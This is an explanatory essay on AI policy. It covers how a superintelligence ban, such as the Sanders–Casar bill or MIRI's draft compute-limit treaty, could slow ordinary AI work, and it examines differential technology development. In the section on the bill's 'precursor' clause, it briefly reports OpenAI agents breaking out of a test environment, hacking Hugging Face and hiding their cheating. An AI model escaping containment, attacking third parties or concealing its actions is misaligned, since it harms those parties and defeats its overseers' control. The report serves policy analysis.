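# Slowing general AI progress as a welcome side effect of a superintelligence ban

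## How a ban on superintelligence could slow other AI work

A ban on superintelligence is a proposed law or treaty that would forbid anyone to build artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than humans. Supporters mostly argue that nobody knows how to control such a system. A ban could also slow work on AI well short of that level, because developers build today's systems with much the same methods, chips and staff they would use to build superintelligence. Critics consider this slowdown a serious loss, while some supporters accept it and others welcome it.

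The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (22 October 2025) names among the signatories Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser. The one-sentence statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". This is a conditional ban, since it would be lifted once those conditions were met. FLI released a poll of Americans at the same time, and according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*,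 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The signatories left the legal drafting to others, and most of the problems with spillover into other AI work start with that drafting.

This section refers to three kinds of AI. Superintelligence, in the strict sense, is AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A single such system would do better biology than the best biologists, write better software than the best engineers, and have a similar lead in nearly every other field. FLI's own definition is slightly looser, with Hardin describing AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". Near-frontier AI means general-purpose systems at or close to the best existing capability but short of superintelligence, such as the strongest models that OpenAI and Anthropic offer through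 ChatGPT and Claude. Narrow AI means systems built for one task or field, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins.

Near-frontier AI is the hard case for anyone drafting a ban on superintelligence. A company that wants superintelligence will probably try to build it by improving its near-frontier models, and for most of that process its work will look just like that of a company that only wants a better product.

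### Two routes of spillover

Spillover is the effect of a ban on AI work that is not superintelligence. It can come about in two ways.

One way a ban could slow other AI work is through its definition of superintelligence, which may cover systems that few people would call superintelligent. A developer whose model meets the definition would have to stop, even if lawmakers did not intend to cover that model.

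A ban could also slow other AI work by making developers cautious, which lawyers call a chilling effect. A developer may believe that a planned model is legal but be unsure that a court would agree. If the penalty for being wrong is large enough, the developer drops the plan. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model would earn a $100 billion company $2 billion, and that an adverse ruling would wipe the company out. The project stops being worth the risk once the company puts the chance of such a ruling at about 2%. A ban based on capability makes that chance harder to estimate, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it, and by then any violation has already happened.

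Either route can slow AI work without the other. A broad rule with a clear limit prohibits a lot of work but deters few people from doing what it permits. If the limit is vague, even a narrow rule that covers almost nothing that exists may keep cautious companies well short of what it prohibits.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill now before the United States Congress illustrates both routes. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Their ban would be permanent, unlike the one in the FLI statement.

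The sponsors' description of what they want to ban changed between 3 and 23 September. On 3 September they released a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), and a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar). The Orlando Advocate reprinted their 23 September announcement. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill text.

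| Version | Performance test | Other systems that count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Press release, 3 September (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) | "surpass human intelligence" | Systems able to overthrow governments, or with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" |
| First summary (Sanders and Casar) | "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or "can easily be modified" to do so | Systems able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
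| Announcement, 23 September (Orlando Advocate) | "exceeds" human performance "across most domains" | Systems able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |
| Bill text, as reported by Stan | Beats human performance in most domains or tasks | Systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

On this account, a system has to beat human performance in most domains under the bill text, as in the later announcement. The only difference is that the bill text adds "or tasks", a phrase kept from the first summary.

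The first summary's wording is very broad. A system need only equal human performance, and a "broad range" of domains could be far fewer than half of them. Near-frontier models already translate, summarise, write code and answer examination questions at least as well as most people do, and a prosecutor could fairly call that a broad range. On a literal reading, the models behind ChatGPT and Claude might already count as superintelligence. The clause about easy modification would widen the definition further. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can download and adjust them, so whether the model is lawful could depend on what other people later manage to do with it.

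The wording at introduction is a good deal narrower, but it leaves open which humans a system should be compared with. The FLI definition compares a system with all humans, while the bill, as Stan reports it, refers only to "human cognitive performance". If the comparison is with an average adult, the best current models plausibly do better in a large share of the domains that people can test in writing, and whether that share amounts to "most" depends on how one divides up human knowledge. If the comparison is with the best specialist in each field, it is much harder to argue that any existing model meets the definition. The phrase "or tasks" allows a second way of counting. Medicine is one domain, but it includes tasks at which a model may beat most doctors, such as recalling drug interactions, and others that it cannot do at all, such as feeling an abdomen for a swelling. Either side in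 a court case could therefore choose tasks that support its argument.

So the redraft makes it unclear whether the ban covers near-frontier models, which it fairly clearly covered before. This probably reduces spillover overall, but some of it would now come from developers being cautious about what the ban covers, rather than from the ban clearly applying to their models.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Republican senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced in September 2025, has wording that falls between the two. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a programme to assess systems that, among other things, "match or exceed human cognition across most domains". Loose wording does less harm in this bill, because the government would assess a model that meets the description, whereas the Sanders and Casar bill would ban it.

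Another part of their bill may matter more for existing models than the definition does. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign the new regulator should watch for, so it is uncertain how strict this part of the bill is. If a precursor alone makes a system unlawful, the clause could cover models that companies have already built. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the models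 also tried to hide their cheating. This is deception in the ordinary sense of the word, whether or not those models exceed human performance in most domains. The weapons clause raises a similar problem for biology, where knowledge that helps to design a drug can overlap with knowledge that helps to design a pathogen.

The bill's penalties make caution more likely. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill would also prohibit acquiring or distributing a superintelligent system, so cloud providers and business customers would have reason to avoid any model that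 might count as one. However, the same article reports that the prison terms are for people who violate the law recklessly. Recklessness in law usually means going ahead despite a serious known risk, so an engineer who reasonably believed that a model fell below the bill's threshold would have some protection. That may not reassure a company's board if the company could be dissolved.

### The separate pause on advanced AI

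Besides the permanent ban, the bill contains a temporary pause on what it calls advanced AI, which is meant to slow near-frontier work. Stan takes the definition from the sponsors' section-by-section summary, which counts a system as advanced if its training took 10^25 or more operations. An operation (a FLOP) is a single arithmetic step by a computer, and the total used in training is a common measure of a model's scale. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach the threshold in under twelve days.

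The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Stan's account gives no fixed end date, so the length of the pause would depend on budgets, appointments and how fast the department could write regulations. A Congress or president that disliked the department could prolong the pause by denying it money or staff. Some slowing would continue afterwards, because a company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call adds that firms would have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public release.

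The threshold is easier to apply than the definition of superintelligence, because a developer can estimate the operations in a training run before it starts and so know in advance whether the pause covers it. Almost all of the slowing therefore comes from the training runs that the pause covers, and little comes from developers holding back out of caution. Drafters who are willing to restrict ordinary large-scale AI work can state the restriction openly with a threshold, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, also does in its draft international agreement. The threshold is crude in its own way, because it counts computation and ignores purpose. The pause would cover a scientific model with a large enough training run, as it would the chatbots, but not a small narrow system. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all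 AI, and he spoke with some excitement about the technology's potential for "medical breakthroughs".

Tom's Guide describes the bill as still in committee, and the Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass in a Congress that Republicans control. Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it. Donald Trump has taken the opposite position, telling the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He had already told his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its documents, which would extend the term to ordinary AI such as spam filters. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI and shares the sponsors' worries,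 gave Sanders and Casar credit for taking the subject seriously but asked for a "more measured approach", Roll Call reports.

### A cost to avoid, a cost worth paying, or a benefit

Critics claim that capable AI could speed up medical and scientific progress, raise productivity and lower prices long before anyone builds superintelligence. A ban that covers such systems, or discourages developers from building them, would delay those gains.

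On the day that Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called "banning advances in artificial intelligence" a profound mistake (ITIF 2026). Axios noted that day that the sponsors had not yet published the full text, so he was responding to the announcement, and their summary still had the "match or exceed" wording. The later, narrower wording addresses part of his complaint, but the pause would still hold up advances in general-purpose AI for as long as it lasted. His statement includes no estimate of how large the lost benefits would be.

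Supporters of a ban respond to this objection differently. The difference would show if they had to choose between two bans equally good at preventing superintelligence, one with no effect on other AI work and one that slowed all of it.

People who regard spillover as a cost would work hard to get a ban that doesn't slow other AI work. FLI presents its campaign this way. Its press release distinguishes the call for a prohibition from "slowing down AI development" and asks instead for controllable tools that solve specific problems in health, energy and education. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, one of the signatories Hardin quotes, wants people to "rapidly develop powerful AI tools" that cure diseases. This position is easy to apply to narrow AI. Its implications are less clear for near-frontier models, which are general by design and are also the most likely route to superintelligence.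 Anyone who holds this view has to care a great deal about how a ban is worded, since the difference between "a broad range" and "most" could decide whether the promise not to slow AI down can be kept.

Other supporters would also prefer a ban that affected only superintelligence, but they doubt that anyone can write one, and they would accept a ban that slows other AI work rather than have none. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, told the Associated Press that the "most likely outcome" of the current path is an existential catastrophe. For someone who believes that, a few years' delay to better software is a small loss. The argument depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is and how much of the risk a ban would remove, and people who think both are low will find it absurd to accept the same delay.

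Some people would prefer a ban that slows all AI work even if they could have one that stopped only superintelligence. They see slower progress in general AI as a benefit in itself, whether or not superintelligence is a concern. Sanders comes closer to this view than most politicians. "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down,'" he said in the Associated Press interview. Six months before the superintelligence bill, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a moratorium on AI data centres. His office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* describes it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". A halt to data centres would reduce the computing available for cancer models as well as chatbots. But Sanders usually ties his pauses to safety rules, so he may not want AI to move slowly once those rules are in place.

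The more developed argument for welcoming a slowdown is about the order in which capabilities arrive. General-purpose AI brings dangerous and protective abilities together, and supporters of the argument hold that slower progress would leave more time to build the protections before the dangers came.

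## Differential technology development and what it implies for a general slowdown

Differential technology development is the strategy of delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones, so that protections arrive before dangers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in 2002, in a paper on how humanity might go extinct. The strategy concerns the order in which technologies arrive, so it does not directly support slowing all of AI equally.

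### Bostrom's principle

*Notes on Differential Technological Development*, by the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024), quotes and discusses a passage in which Bostrom says it is probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Bostrom adds that for some technologies, such as destructive nanobots that copy themselves, a single breach of a ban could be fatal. He argues that people can still influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps the order in which technologies arrive. In biotechnology, he says, they should promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors and hold back biological weapons. In nanotechnology, they should have defences in place "before offensive capabilities become available to many independent powers".

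Bostrom also considered a development neutral for security if it advances offence and defence equally, unless responsible countries make it. By the same reasoning, a policy that held back offence and defence equally would be roughly neutral too. Yet he listed superintelligence among the technologies worth getting early. He thought it could advise on policy and would shorten the dangerous period between the first harmful nanomachines and adequate defences against them. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as an example of differential technology development, and he objects that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped offence more than defence. Still, someone can accept the principle and want AI to progress faster, because applying it requires judging how each technology affects the risk from the others.

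In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom answers the objection that if a technology is feasible, somebody will build it anyway. He supposes that people will eventually obtain all important basic capabilities unless research effectively ceases, but argues that it still matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context. An Effective Altruism Forum summary, *Differential technological development*, quotes the argument.

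The summary also quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on the value of speeding up progress in general. Replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would have made the nineteenth century a lot more fun, he writes, but "in the long run all of the same things happen (just 100 years sooner)". Christiano was responding to people who want everything to go faster, but his argument applies equally to slowing everything down, if that includes the laws, institutions and safety research that a slowdown is supposed to help.

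### Technologies that raise risk and technologies that lower it

For twenty years the idea was discussed mostly by people who already worried about human extinction. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, tried to make it usable by research funders and regulators. They distinguish technologies that increase a given risk from those that reduce it, and their model case is climate change, where governments promoted low-emission energy to replace fossil fuels.

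Anders Sandberg, one of the co-authors, explains the risk-reducing group at more length in a later chapter (Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*). Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, like the coded locks used on nuclear weapons since the 1960s, called permissive action links. Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing the dangerous technology, as airbags do for cars. Substitutes deliver the same benefit with less risk. Solar power is the obvious success, since the price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total volume shipped. In AI, training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons would be a safety technology. Better screening of DNA orders would be a defence against people who misuse the model's advice. A narrow medical system might substitute for a general one, if it can do the same job.

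Differential technology development requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to be able to change when it arrives. Sandbrink and his co-authors find both "sometimes viable", and they offer the approach as one lens for generating policy options, which then need wider scrutiny. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink 2024), the peer-reviewed version, changes the name but keeps these claims. Sandberg says the approach works best when a protective technology has mainly direct effects, and is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are unpredictable and often mix good with bad. This limitation applies to near-frontier AI, which is among the most general-purpose technologies.

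Sandberg also prefers speeding up protections to slowing dangers. Restraint requires every capable developer to hold back, and with enough developers, one will eventually misjudge the risk and go ahead, whereas a protective project needs only one willing funder. He adds that researchers resist any threat to their funding and welcome new money, so acceleration is easier to win support for. These arguments don't show that acceleration is enough, but they do mean that someone who wants protections first has a way to pursue them without slowing anything down.

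### Disagreement about what counts as protective

People often shorten the principle to "build defensive technologies before offensive ones", but Nielsen thinks this is much less clear than it sounds. A missile shield, for example, intercepts weapons, but it may also make a country more willing to strike first by removing its fear of retaliation. Many analysts made this criticism of Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme. Conversely, weapons kept for retaliation after a nuclear attack could devastate a country, but they are meant to deter anyone from using such weapons.

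Nielsen's other cases are closer to civilian research. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or give companies and governments a way to influence what people think. Geoengineering could limit climate change or disrupt the Indian monsoon. An attacker could vaccinate his own side and withhold the vaccine from the other, although Nielsen thinks vaccines are protective overall. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed surveillance among the risk-reducing technologies, whereas Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. He reports that well-informed people often say these cases are unambiguous but then disagree about the answer.

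Nielsen still holds to the principle. Existing technologies are often easy to classify, as with flame-retardant building materials or improvements in aircraft safety. For the long-run effects of new technologies, he recommends repeated evaluation by independent sources, though he wonders whether the category is defined well enough to be useful.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to slow some AI capabilities and speed up others, because a regulator would have to decide which to slow and which to speed up. A general slowdown doesn't require that classification. Nielsen describes a rough precedent in nuclear power. Opposition never stopped it altogether, but he finds it plausible that opposition stopped or long delayed certain nuclear technologies by making development so expensive that engineers explored far fewer designs. He leaves open whether that was good for humanity. The engineers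 may have missed safer reactors as well as dangerous ones.

### Slowing everything and slowing one thing

Suppose that a dangerous capability will arrive in 6 years and the protection against it in 8, leaving people exposed for 2 years. Halving the speed of work on both delays the capability to 12 years and the protection to 16, so the exposed period grows to 4 years. If a policy instead halves the speed of the dangerous work alone, the protection arrives 4 years before the capability.

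| Policy | Danger arrives (year) | Protection arrives (year) | Years without protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No slowdown | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Both at half speed | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| Only the dangerous work at half speed | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Only the protective work at half speed | 6 | 16 | 10 |

If a policy multiplies the wait for the danger by a and the wait for the protection by b, the danger arrives after 6a years and the protection after 8b. Protection comes first only if 8b is less than 6a, so b/a must be below 3/4. A policy that doubles the wait for the danger therefore reverses the order if it lengthens the wait for the protection by less than half.

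A policy can also help without reversing the order, because the gap shrinks whenever the policy delays the protection by fewer years than the danger. Doubling the wait for the danger adds 6 years, so the gap shrinks if the protection is delayed by fewer than 6 years and closes if it is delayed by 4 or fewer. A uniform slowdown widens the gap because the protection was further away to begin with, so the same factor delays it by more years. If the protection had been due in 6 years and the danger in 8, halving both speeds would have doubled the protection's lead from 2 years to 4.

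There is some reason to expect dangerous technologies to arrive before protective ones. Nielsen observes that markets supply safety quickly when a product visibly harms the people who buy it. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm takes a long time to appear, is hard to measure or falls on third parties, as it would if an AI model helped someone build a pathogen.

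A 4-year gap is twice as bad as a 2-year gap only if each exposed year is just as dangerous as before. If attackers also worked at half speed, they might do half as much damage a year, and the total damage would be the same. This is Christiano's case, in which everything happens later and nothing else changes. But slowing AI would not slow everything, which gives supporters of a general slowdown a good reply.

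Much protective work, such as legislative debate, installing factory equipment and running medical trials, proceeds at about the same speed regardless of AI progress. Suppose that such work makes up half of the 8 years of protective work. If a slowdown halves the speed of all AI work equally, the other 4 years become 8, and the gap closes because the protection arrives after 12 years, at the same time as the danger.

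More generally, let f be the share of the protective work whose pace doesn't depend on AI. The factor b is then f + (1 − f)a, and the gap is 8f + 8(1 − f)a − 6a years. Each increase of 1 in a changes the gap by 2 − 8f years, so slowing AI shortens the gap if f is above a quarter and lengthens it if f is below. For other dates, the break-even share is the original gap divided by the original wait for the protection. For a given wait, a smaller original gap means that less of the protective work has to be independent of AI for a general slowdown to help.

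*Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of how fast to scale up a technology that may prove harmful, allows for this kind of protection. In the model, a harmful technology can become safe at some rate while society waits. That rate is the same or slower at larger scale, because large-scale harms are harder to mitigate. Waiting therefore gives society more time and keeps the problem small enough to fix. This is an optional assumption, and the model is mainly about what society learns about a technology by expanding it slowly.

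It remains unclear how large f is. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if AI took over much of AI research and progress sped up. They point out that understanding a new technology and responding to it already takes years, and that institutions may not speed up along with AI. Workers could lose their jobs faster than they can retrain, for instance. But faster progress could also prompt politicians to act sooner, and AI forecasting tools could help people adapt. Both possibilities would make f smaller than it looks, because part of the institutional response would then depend on AI.

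Dangers and protections also usually arrive in stages. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) compares the interval between deployments of important new capabilities with the time needed to assess and respond to each one. If, hypothetically, such capabilities reached users every four months and an adequate response took six, regulators would still be working on one change when the next arrived. An eight-month interval would let them finish. The gap between capability and control grows when capability rises faster than control, but a late response does not by itself mean this is happening. Existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or a developer may hold back deployment until new controls are ready.

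### Whom a slowdown would actually slow

A leaky ban could come close to the last row of the table, in which only protective work slows down. Sandberg reviews attempts to suppress technologies, from margarine to nuclear weapons, and finds that none was watertight. He also finds that research and commerce are more sensitive to bans than the technologies themselves. Researchers mostly work openly and want to follow the law, and businesses try to avoid lawsuits, while criminals are already breaking the law. Drug prohibition drastically reduced scientific research into the banned drugs, but illegal producers kept inventing new drugs and new ways to make them.

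If an AI ban worked like drug prohibition, b would be larger than a, and the ban would lengthen the exposed period. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Sandberg's review suggests that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, as training a near-frontier model does. Running or adapting a published model needs much less, so a ban could probably slow the arrival of new dangerous capabilities more than it could slow the misuse of existing ones.

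*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) quantifies the choice between restraining dangerous technologies and building protective ones. It models technologies that help states acquire nuclear weapons secretly and technologies that detect such efforts, and it allows states to take more risks when detection lags. In the scenario with the fastest AI progress, the chance of undetected proliferation within ten years is 76%, and a very large investment in detection reduces it only to about 59%. In a middle scenario, the same investment reduces the chance from about 30% to about 12%, and where AI has only limited effects, it removes nearly all the risk.

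Detection falls behind in the fast scenario because proliferation technologies grow so quickly. Once their growth rate passes roughly 1 a year, restraint, such as export controls and rules on access to model weights, does better in the model than more spending on detectors. These results depend on assumed growth rates that nobody can measure yet, but they suggest that Sandberg's preference for speeding up protections suits slow-moving dangers better than fast ones. They don't support slowing detection along with proliferation.

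Some dangers may never have adequate protections. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology, since the defences would have to work in every relevant domain, against every weapon of mass destruction. If no protection is coming, b doesn't matter, and anything that delays the danger gains time. Supporters of a ban usually have this argument in mind for superintelligence itself. It is harder to make for near-frontier AI, which also brings some of the protections.

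### When the protection needs the danger first

The example so far treats the two technologies as separate projects, but they are often linked. Sandberg notes that some technologies cannot exist before others, as a telegraph cannot exist before electricity. A protection may likewise depend on the technology it protects against. If engineers need to work with a dangerous system for 2 years before they can defend against it, delaying the system from year 6 to year 12 also delays the protection from year 8 to year 14. The selective slowdown that looked good in the table then leaves the gap at 2 years.

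The objection holds for only some technologies. Sandberg's best counterexample is encryption. A mature quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption in use today, and government agencies and companies are developing replacements before anyone has such a machine. They can do this because mathematicians know what a quantum computer could calculate. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what the next general AI model will be able to do, and whether safety research has to wait for frontier models is disputed.

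When the dependence is real, a policy can still change how fast the danger spreads. Bostrom's 2002 wording allowed for this, since he wanted nanotechnology defences in place before many powers had the offensive capability, which could be some time after the first power had it. Suppose again that one laboratory has the dangerous system after 6 years and defenders need 2 more. If attackers cannot get an equivalent until year 9, the defence is ready a year before they can strike. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) likewise claims, in the first version of its abstract, that the approach can be useful even late in a harmful technology's spread.

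### Software vulnerabilities

General models that find flaws in software are a hard case for the principle, because the same capability is both dangerous and protective. A model that can find a mistake in a program helps attackers break in and helps maintainers repair it. No policy can slow the development of this skill for attackers without also slowing it for maintainers. In the notation above, a and b are equal until somebody finds the flaw.

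Anthropic faced this problem in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies and maintainers of important software access to the model for defensive work, but withheld it from the public. It was trying to change the order in which people received a capability that already existed. Chan and colleagues similarly ask whether defenders can deploy such dual-use systems before harmful uses spread.

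Restricted access gives defenders a lead until another developer trains a comparable model or somebody steals the first one. It also helps only the defenders with access. A small hospital that runs old software may not hear of a flaw until a patch appears, if anyone writes one. A slowdown of near-frontier AI could extend the lead by delaying comparable models. It could therefore complement a programme like Glasswing, provided that it began after defenders had the capability and applied to the developers who would otherwise catch up.

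The steps after a flaw is discovered give another reason to think a slowdown might favour defence. A maintainer has to write a fix, test it and persuade users to install it, and much of that takes weeks or months however good the model is, so this work has a high f. Fixes also accumulate. If the best available model stayed the same for several years, defenders could search important programs with it repeatedly and fix most of what it found, whereas each more capable model may find flaws its predecessor missed. New code would keep adding flaws, though, and many devices never receive updates.

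*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) warns that it is risky for defenders to base security plans on the hope that regulation, economic constraints or diminishing returns will slow AI down. Existing models already strain current defences, especially when they can use tools and act on their own, and AI progress has tended to stall and then jump. This argument is about what defenders should assume, so it does not show that a deliberate slowdown would be harmful. But it implies that if a slowdown kept better hacking agents from defenders, they would be exposed to the capabilities attackers already have, and poorly prepared if a less cautious developer made the next jump.

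### Forethought's proposal for differential AI development

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has tried to apply the principle within AI. Its *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* criticises plans to put all AI training above some computing threshold under one international project, because they would prohibit outsiders from developing the most helpful capabilities as well as the most dangerous ones. On this view, the temporary pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, which also relies on a computing threshold, has the same fault.

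Forethought worries most about AI that can do AI research, including machine-learning engineering and chip design. It expects progress to become extremely fast once AI can fully automate that work, so that systems people can easily control are quickly followed by superintelligence that they may not be able to control. Governments and companies would have little time to respond, and a small lead over rivals could become decisive. Forethought would therefore give the international project a monopoly only on training runs that both exceed the computing threshold and aim to build AI that can either meaningfully automate AI research or produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens.

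Companies could continue other large training runs. In one version of the plan, they would need permission, which would go to trusted developers that accepted oversight and agreed not to improve the automation of AI research. In the other, they could train without permission, but producing a large model that meaningfully improved such automation would be illegal. Forethought considers the first version more restrictive and the second riskier.

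Meanwhile, governments would pay for capabilities that help people manage rapid change, such as forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, education, and finding agreements that benefit both sides. Governments could use grants, prizes, and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy access to a system if somebody builds one that performs well enough. Forethought would like these fields to have narrow superintelligence, as chess already does, before more general or more dangerous systems exist. The strict definition of superintelligence would not cover these narrow systems, but a loosely worded law might.

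In the earlier example, the proposal raises a and lowers b. Forethought also expects it to be easier to accept than a blanket ban. Companies could still do profitable research at the frontier, and countries outside the project would have less reason to race if they could use most of its benefits. A country might even benefit from letting a rival have some of these systems. For example, an AI that finds mutually beneficial treaties is more useful when both sides use one.

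One reader objected that it would be difficult to draw a bright line around AI that can meaningfully do AI research on its own. Forethought answers worries of this kind by noting that the law forbids financial fraud without listing every form it can take. Only a handful of companies could afford training runs above the threshold, so inspectors could audit models during training and work inside the companies. That addresses much of the enforcement problem, but it is less helpful to a company that wants to know in advance whether a model is lawful. Forethought also concedes that third parties might turn a permitted model into a prohibited one by training it further.

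The larger difficulty is that the restriction would catch a lot of ordinary AI work. Chan and colleagues describe software engineering as a key component of AI research, and many of the leading companies' recent products automate it. They cite figures that 47% of developers use AI tools daily and that AI generates half of the new code at Google. A model good enough to be a valuable programmer is likely to be useful to AI researchers, and the same skill with code lets a model find vulnerabilities for defenders. Forethought's restriction would probably slow fewer kinds of AI work than a blanket threshold would, but they would include coding, which companies currently sell most eagerly.

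## The argument that a general slowdown is desirable

Supporters of a ban can answer the complaint about lost benefits with an argument that has five premises:

1. Progress in general-purpose AI is the main input to superintelligence, so a ban has to restrain it.
2. Nobody can say where AI becomes catastrophically dangerous, so the legal limit has to be well below any plausible danger point.
3. Better algorithms erode any fixed limit, so a ban has to restrain research as well as large training runs.
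4. People can use the extra time to make AI safer and to prepare institutions for it.
5. The benefits forgone are smaller than the risk avoided, or people can get them another way.

This numbered version is reconstructed from several works, none of which sets out the argument in quite this form. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) come closest to holding all five premises, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their co-author Peter Barnett says more about the unknown danger point and the effect of better algorithms in *The Closing Window* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, defend limits on research and play down the forgone benefits in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, argues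 for buying time. Since most of these people work at MIRI, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and his co-authors published their draft in November 2025 to show how governments could put the Statement on Superintelligence into practice. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model.

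| Training run | Rule in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors approve it on site and it uses only listed techniques |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s in a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI work, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size needs about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so an unmonitored owner could easily reach the lower limit but would struggle to reach the upper one.

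These limits would stop near-frontier training. The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the Sanders and Casar pause would begin. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceed it, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train a successor on the same scale.

The draft also restricts research, because AI could otherwise keep improving even with a fixed amount of computation. The restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose systems significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, would stay legal if it did not advance general cognitive abilities. The agreement's technical body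 could also authorise training for medical technology, self-driving cars and other uses it considers safe, even above 10^24 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues admit that their plan "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities". They also expect it to hurt industry and financial markets and to give up the American lead in AI. They would accept these losses, for decades if necessary, because they think a race to superintelligence is worse.

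The draft's legal definition of superintelligence differs from the strict one. It covers any AI whose cognitive performance is so far above human level that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. In practice the definition would matter little, since the draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. As with the Sanders and Casar pause, a clear numerical limit also rules out a great many training runs that are nowhere near superintelligence.

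### Whether general capability leads to superintelligence

The case for restraining general-purpose AI starts with the fact that more computation and better algorithms each improve a model at many tasks at once. Scher and colleagues expect these improvements to produce AI that matches humans in every cognitive field before they produce superintelligence. They worry most about a model that can automate AI research, because it could design its own successors within months or a few years. Barnett therefore counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to build a directly harmful one, or if somebody could modify it to do so.

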